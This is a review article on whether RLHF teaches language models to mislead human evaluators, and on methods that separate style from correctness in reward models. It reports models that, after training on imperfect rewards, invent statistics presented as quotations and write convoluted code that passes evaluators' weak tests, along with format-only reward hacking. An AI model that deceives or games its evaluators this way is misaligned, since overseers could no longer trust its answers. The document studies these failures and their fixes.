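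Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether polished answers hide errors in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They trained small language models on rewards meant to resemble human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. The evaluators didn't know which version had written each answer.

The reading task used questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A model based on Llama 2 7B chose an answer and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

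For the programming task, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python solutions to problems from APPS, a benchmark that averages 34 unit tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgments.

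Accuracy barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval and false positives rose in all of them.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

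Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. If they had included every wrong answer, the rate could have risen because training corrected the obvious errors and left those that had always been hard to spot, even if the model presented its errors no differently.

Greater leniency can't explain these results. In programming, the evaluators' error rate rose by as much as their approval rate, so nearly all the additional approvals were for wrong programs. In the first reading experiment, if the share of correct answers stayed the same, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers and about 5 fewer correct ones per 100 answers. Their error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

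The evaluators hadn't become careless either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540). Depending on the experiment, 71% to 90% of them made more errors after the model's training.

The researchers also trained models on a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy improved, and false positives rose much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. In the reading task, the model's explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

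### What the wrong answers looked like

In the reading task, the trained model argued for wrong answers more persuasively than the original model did. The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and evaluators noticed. The trained model argued consistently for one answer and invented more plausible evidence. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics presented as quotations. One evaluator accepted them, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

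After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated nesting. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on the three to five tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The original model's program, also wrong, passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the evaluator's first test. Evaluators also often looked first for code that could crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model was less likely to write such code.

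The programming result therefore came from weak tests, not from a reward for conventional style. The reward was verifiable and ignored style, but the tests covered too little, like a leap-year test that checks only recent years. The programs that fooled people looked more like the clumsy leap-year function than the polished one.

### A dispute over the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, published in the ICLR 2026 blog-post track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the training code may explain much of the reading result. They found that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens. According to their check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument.

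Under these conditions, the model could rarely find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so sounding right was almost the only way to raise the reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Arena-based rewards, but used the full stories and the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

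*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

The second point has some merit, because many data workers have little time for each task. But even a hurried annotator usually has some evidence of whether an answer is correct, whereas these reward models had very little. The reading experiment is best understood as an extreme case, in which the reward depends almost entirely on persuasion. However, accuracy improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, which is hard to reconcile with the critique. If that run used the same shortened stories,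 they must have contained some useful information.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so the false positive rate of their corrected model is unknown. It gives far fewer wrong answers, but the remaining 28% could be just as convincing as the original model's errors. They also did not retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems had been cut short, and a limit of 384 tokens per program may have encouraged dense code. Even so, the researchers said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect.

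No published experiment appears to have measured how often evaluators accept wrong answers (the false positive rate) before and after preference training on a model from 2025 or 2026. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closest, comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The share of answers rated perfect rose to more than 80%, and misleading language became more common. In a test of political neutrality, vague qualifiers increased by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2%, and true but misleading statements by 4.1%. These results fit the claim that polished answers hide errors, but they don't show that evaluators accepted more wrong answers.

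### Confident tone and longer explanations

The reading experiment changed argument and tone together. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied tone by giving language models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain when writing news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated each answer's overall quality, and another marked its errors. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

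Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowdworkers nevertheless reported more errors in the cautious answers, because the uncertain tone made them seem less accurate than they were.

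Complex language did not hide errors as assertiveness did. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, although the researchers found fewer in the complex answers. Long words and technical terms are closer than assertiveness to the formal style that essay markers reward, so this result is some evidence against the idea that conventional style hides errors.

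Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings, but this doesn't show that tone raised the ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive. Factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals to answer did. A preference label based on overall quality could therefore underweight factual errors even when the annotator notices them. The models wrote a new answer for each instruction, so content changed along with tone. The researchers also acknowledge that their error counts were not strictly unbiased.

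Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of responses as well as their stated certainty. In their main experiment, 179 people estimated how likely it was that a language model had answered a question correctly. Each response said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Some responses contained only this statement and the answer, with a median of nine words. Others added an explanation, with a median of 24 to 34 words for the short version and 64 to 115 for the long one, depending on the model.

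People were more confident in an answer when the model said it was sure and when the explanation was longer. To measure whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 by chance. Long explanations did not help people judge. People scored 0.54 with them and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference too small to mean much.

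Because the longer explanations gave more reasons for the answer, the experiment varied the amount of argument as well as length. Most participants also lacked specialist knowledge, so they may have been easier to persuade than an expert with time to check.

A confident tone can be useful if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues showed this by selecting only the responses whose stated certainty matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in this subset. Reward models that penalize hedging, like those Fein and colleagues tested, would make tone a less useful guide to whether an answer is right.

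In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checking factual claims were 61% accurate without evidence and 87% accurate with a correct explanation from ChatGPT. When the explanation was wrong, they did worse than chance. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with correct ones, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. With passages retrieved from other sources instead, people were only 79% accurate on the claims ChatGPT got right, but their accuracy fell much less on the claims it got wrong.

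Readers can also overlook what is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people could find flaws in a model's reasoning and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion. When people took an omitted step to be too obvious to mention, they accepted the reasoning without asking whether that step was justified. Similarly, a reader who already believes that the polished leap-year function works could mistake its missing century rule for concise code.

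### When clear form helps and when it misleads

Wen and colleagues' programming experiment provides some evidence that clear form can also make errors easier to find. In one case, the original model's program was structured clearly enough for evaluators to see that it failed to handle a condition. They struggled to follow the trained model's tangled program, wrote three tests, and accepted the program when it passed them all. The polished leap-year function is likewise easy to check for anyone who knows the century rule, since its logic fits on one line.

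Conventional form may discourage readers from checking for errors. Hellendoorn and colleagues found that code resembling the rest of a project tended to get less thorough reviews. Ease of reading, a form of processing fluency, can also make a text seem true. A reassuring comment made AI judges accept more wrong programs.

*HoT* (2025) tested highlighted chain of thought, a format meant to help people check a language model's answers. The model repeats the question with the key facts marked, then marks where its answer uses them. Readers see the marked passages as highlights, so they can compare the answer with the question more easily.

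The highlights made checking faster. People accepted 84.5% of correct answers with highlights and 78.8% without them. But they rejected only 54.8% of wrong answers with highlights, a lower share than without them. They may have taken the highlights as a sign that the model had used the facts properly, even when its reasoning was wrong.

The method also improved the models' own accuracy on arithmetic, by an average of 2.6 percentage points across five models. It could therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones harder to notice. Whether readers benefit overall depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm results from accepting an error.

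Adding highlights is closer to a pure change of form than adding a fabricated statistic or a claim of certainty, but highlights are not a conventional part of most writing. A direct test of conventional form would change only the register, layout or coding idiom of wrong answers, keep their arguments and level of certainty fixed, and have evaluators judge the versions under a time limit. RM-Bench used a similar design to show that reward models often prefer a wrong answer that is longer or better formatted, but it doesn't show how often people accept such an answer as correct.

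## Trials of methods that separate style from correctness

Developers can try to separate style from correctness in the preference labels, in the reward model's scores, in the formula for the reward, or when they use the finished model. RM-Bench pairs right and wrong answers in matched and mismatched styles, which makes it useful for judging repairs to labels and scores. A repair that only stopped a reward model from responding to style would bring its accuracy on easy and hard pairs close to its current accuracy on normal pairs. To do better, the reward model would have to improve at recognizing correct answers.

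### Changing the preference labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues had found that reward models penalize jargon and vagueness less than people do, and they tried to correct this with new training pairs. They selected pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They kept the original preference, so only the rejected answer in each new pair had the feature. They then fine-tuned four existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature.

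The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of test pairs before the repair and 32.5% after it. Disagreement fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, which accounted for most of the improvement. The 3-point drop for length was well within the margin of error. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, hardly changed. The repair takes few resources, but developers have to know which feature to target. The test also measured agreement with people's preferences, so it does not show whether the repaired reward models would reject more answers that are polished but wrong.

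In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used new pairs on a much larger scale. GPT-4o mini rewrote some answers to change their length but not their meaning, and made the content of others worse without changing their length. If changes in length alone usually reversed an existing reward model's choice, the researchers treated the original choice as biased and trained on the reversed one. They generated about 945,000 pairs and used 412,286 of them.

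The training removed most of the preference for length, but the reward model was still little better than guessing. On Arena pairs in which voters preferred a much shorter answer, its agreement with voters rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. On RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%.

Wang and colleagues added no pairs and instead changed how much each existing pair counted. They sampled many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and recorded each copy's loss on the training pairs and on RM-Bench. If copies that do well on a certain training pair also tend to do well on hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. They measured this influence as

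$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\; \ell_z - L)$$

Here φ is the loss on a group of RM-Bench pairs, ℓ_z is the loss on training pair *z*, and *L* is the average loss over all training pairs. A negative χ means that giving *z* more weight should reduce φ. The researchers solved for weights that would raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones, then retrained the reward model. About 5% of the 74,508 weights were negative, and for these pairs they swapped the winner and the loser.

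Overall, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% in chat, but only from 29.1% to 29.4% in programming. Before the repair, the reward model had picked the correct program in only 52.2% of normal pairs, so it would have been close to guessing even with no style bias. Ignoring documentation doesn't help a reward model choose the correct leap-year function if it can't detect that the other function is missing the century rule.

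Measuring the influence of every pair took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and each new set of weights requires another training run. The weights can be reused, but mainly within a model family. Weights computed on Gemma 2 9B raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points for the 2B version and 13.6 for the 27B version, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. RM-Bench was also both the target and the test, which favors the method. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, which the researchers had also consulted when choosing their settings, fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

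### Correcting the scores

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and adjust its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of the answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they plot the scores of many answers against their lengths and fit a smooth curve *b*. The corrected lead of answer A over answer B is

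$$\Delta = r(A) - r(B) - \big[b(\text{length of }A) - b(\text{length of }B)\big]$$

One correction for length subtracts from each answer's score the average score of answers of similar length. If 300-word answers average 2.0 points and 100-word answers average 1.2, for example, a 300-word answer must score more than 0.8 points higher than a 100-word answer to rank above it. Across 33 reward models, the best version of this correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

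Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, adjusted neurons inside the reward model instead. They looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and words shared with the prompt. When the reward model scored an answer, they replaced the activity of these neurons, less than 2% of the total, with its median value.

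They also tested the length correction of Huang and colleagues on RM-Bench. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

| Reward model | Repair | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (Gemma 2 2B) | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM (Gemma 2 2B) | Length correction | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| GRM (Gemma 2 2B) | Neuron intervention | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
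| FsfairX | Length correction | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX | Neuron intervention | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reweighted training pairs | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

After the length correction, style had almost no effect on GRM's scores. It overcorrected FsfairX, which then favored short, plain answers. FsfairX's overall accuracy stayed at 71.3% because its gains on hard pairs were offset by about equal losses on easy ones. The neuron intervention avoided this trade-off but barely improved accuracy on hard pairs. None of the repairs changed normal accuracy by more than two points, so they affected which mistakes the reward models made much more than how many they made.

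The correction may overshoot because it fits one curve to answers from many prompts. If one kind of prompt gets answers that are both longer and better, the curve counts the difference in quality as a bonus for length. Fein and colleagues warn that such corrections may not carry over to choices between answers to the same prompt.

Their own correction uses the list of numbers **h** that a reward model computes for an answer just before turning it into a score. They averaged these lists over padded correct answers, did the same for concise ones, and took the difference, scaled to length one, as the direction **p**. The correction removes whatever part of **h** lies along it:

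$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The correction works whether a reward model favors or penalizes length, so it reduced both the older DeBERTa model's bias toward long answers and the newer models' bias against them. Fein and colleagues then had five reward models choose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems. The correction raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%, but average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar correction for sycophancy failed because it also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right.

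### When style should count

Removing a preference for style does harm when the style is part of quality or evidence of it. RM-Bench includes sensitive requests that an assistant should answer, where the correct choice is a full reply and the wrong one is a refusal. After the reweighting by Wang and colleagues, accuracy on the easy pairs for these requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. They traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal less than half its length. The method had learned to give such pairs less weight because the preferred answer was so much longer, and it had reversed the labels of more than a quarter of them. Restoring their normal weight reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 and preserved the gain on hard pairs.

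A second version set separate targets for each subject and avoided the collapse. It raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points instead of 14.2 and lowered its RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

Confident wording can carry information too. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether reward models preferred high confidence on the questions they judged correctly. For Skywork's Qwen-based 8B model, the correlation between preferring high confidence and judging correctly was 0.18, and removing the directions for confidence raised it to 0.39. For the Llama-based model, removing them lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing them at half strength left the Llama-based model's correlation at 0.35 and raised the Qwen-based model's to 0.33.

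The new pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues carry a similar risk, because the losing answer always has the feature. Before the repair, people and reward models liked structured answers about equally. Afterward, their disagreement on these answers rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although the increase could be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only part of the estimated bonus when length and quality are correlated. Deciding how much to subtract requires knowing how much of the preference is justified, which is what the developer was trying to find out. For the leap-year functions, the ideal reward would still favor documentation and sensible names, but only when comparing functions that work.

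### Paying for format only when the answer is right

Suppose a developer tests each leap-year function on 1900 and 2000 as well as ordinary years. Let *c* be 1 if the function passes and 0 if it fails, and let *f* be 1 if the code is polished and 0 if it is clumsy. An additive reward is *c* + 0.5*f*. A *gated* reward is *c*(1 + 0.5*f*), so polish increases the reward only if the function passes.

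| Function | Additive reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Polished and correct | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Clumsy but correct | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Polished but wrong for 1900 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clumsy and wrong for 1900 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas rank every correct function above every wrong one, but they create different incentives for a model that is usually wrong. Suppose 10% of its functions are correct and none is polished. Polishing them all without fixing any bugs would raise its average additive reward from 0.1 to 0.6, as much as getting another 50% of its functions right. The same polish would raise its average gated reward only from 0.1 to 0.15. In general, adding polish to every answer raises the average additive reward by the full format bonus *w*, but raises the average gated reward by only *w* times the share of correct answers.

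Additive and gated rewards differ most on prompts the model always gets wrong. Many reinforcement-learning methods compare several attempts at the same prompt and reinforce the better ones. If every attempt fails the correctness test, an additive reward can distinguish them only by format, so the model learns only format. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists a rising format reward with accuracy stuck at zero as a warning sign and recommends gating the format reward on correctness: "never pay the model for looking right while being wrong".

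Under gating, a model that never succeeds gets zero for every attempt and has nothing to learn from. Verma's remedies include easier tasks and partial credit for partly correct answers. Gating also fails when the test misses errors. If the developer tests only recent years, the polished wrong function passes and gets 1.5, while the clumsy correct one gets 1.0, whereas without the format bonus they would have tied.

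### Rubrics and verifiable rewards

Where no test exists, a judge has to decide whether an answer is correct. A rubric could require the judge to compare factual accuracy first and consider style only if the answers are equally accurate. No trial seems to have measured the effect of this instruction alone. AI graders have penalized informal essays even when told to ignore style, so the instruction might not be enough.

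Trials of other rubrics have had mixed results. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics that a model writes for each prompt before the judge compares the answers. When Qwen3-8B used its own rubrics, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger judge, stayed at about 68%. The model writes these rubrics without seeing the answers, so they can require surface features and omit the difference that matters. A rubric for the leap-year request might require clear names and documentation without mentioning century years.

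Yue and colleagues got much better results from reusable instructions for each kind of task, which a model developed from 100 labeled examples. The instructions include a procedure for comparing answers and can specify when factual accuracy takes priority. On factual questions, they raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 52.2% to 64.3% and DeepSeek's from 69.1% to 84.4%. However, the instructions need to fit the task. In one test, instructions developed for a different category lowered accuracy on factual questions by 21 points. The researchers have not yet used the method in reinforcement learning.

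Verifiable rewards don't require judging style, but they work only for tasks whose answers can be checked, and they measure only what is checked. Verma describes two versions of a search agent with the same accuracy, one that looked up its answers and one that guessed from memory. A reward for correct answers alone would score them equally, although the version that guessed would do worse on unfamiliar questions. Such a reward can also let readability decline, and training on checkable tasks may be one reason recent models write denser prose. A clarity bonus given only to correct answers could help, but it would require judging the style of those answers.

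### Asking for several answers

Users can also change how they prompt a finished model. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. Preference training can make a model more predictable, so that it usually gives its most typical joke when asked for one. When asked for several with probabilities, its typical response is a list that reflects more of the range it learned as a base model.

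In the earlier example of three equally good answers, training reduced the least common answer's share from one in five to one in twenty. If the trained model listed all three with the base model's probabilities, a program could use those probabilities to draw one at random and restore the original shares. The model writes the probabilities as text, so they may not match the base model's. Even so, creative writing produced with this method was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as writing requested directly. The method requires no training, but the user pays for several answers to get one.

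This restores variety without changing the labels or the reward model, so it doesn't correct a reward that prefers wrong answers. If the base model gave a wrong answer ten times as often as the correct one, a model that recovered its probabilities perfectly would too. A list makes the correct function more likely to appear, but someone then has to pick it out. A reward model that favors polish could choose the wrong function again, whereas a unit test that includes 1900 would reject it.

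### Do the gains last through training?

Reweighting the training pairs and correcting for length both improve results on RM-Bench when style and correctness conflict. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues trained an assistant with their repaired reward models, and Fein and colleagues used theirs only to choose among finished answers.

Huang and colleagues used original and length-corrected scores to label answers to about 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the labels with DPO. The table shows the models' average scores on eight benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

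| Assistant | Reward model | Before DPO | Original scores | Length-corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | FsfairX | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | GRM (Llama 3 8B) | 62.7 | 60.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | FsfairX | 63.7 | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GRM (Llama 3 8B) | 63.7 | 55.3 | 58.3 |

Preference training lowered the average benchmark score every time. The correction recovered between a third and two-thirds of the loss, but every assistant still did worse than before DPO. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each character worked nearly as well. These benchmarks don't set style against correctness, so they show that the correction preserves some of a model's ability, but they don't show that the model has stopped preferring polished but wrong answers.

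Shinoda and colleagues ran a similar experiment and measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA. Compared with the original reward models, their intervention changed the assistants' scores by +1.0, −0.3, +0.3 and +0.4 points. Differences this small could be due to chance. The version of the test they used measures the probability a model assigns to true statements, not whether it writes them.

Kim and colleagues reported the largest gain after full training. Their assistant's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, while its answers became about half as long. Brevity alone doesn't explain the gain, because an assistant trained with a different length correction wrote equally short answers and had a win rate of only 12.2%. But AlpacaEval measures an AI judge's preferences, and Kim and colleagues did not measure how many answers were correct.

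Rewarding correctness directly produces the clearest gains in accuracy after full training. Wen and colleagues did this in their reading and programming experiments, but it works only for tasks with known answers or thorough tests.
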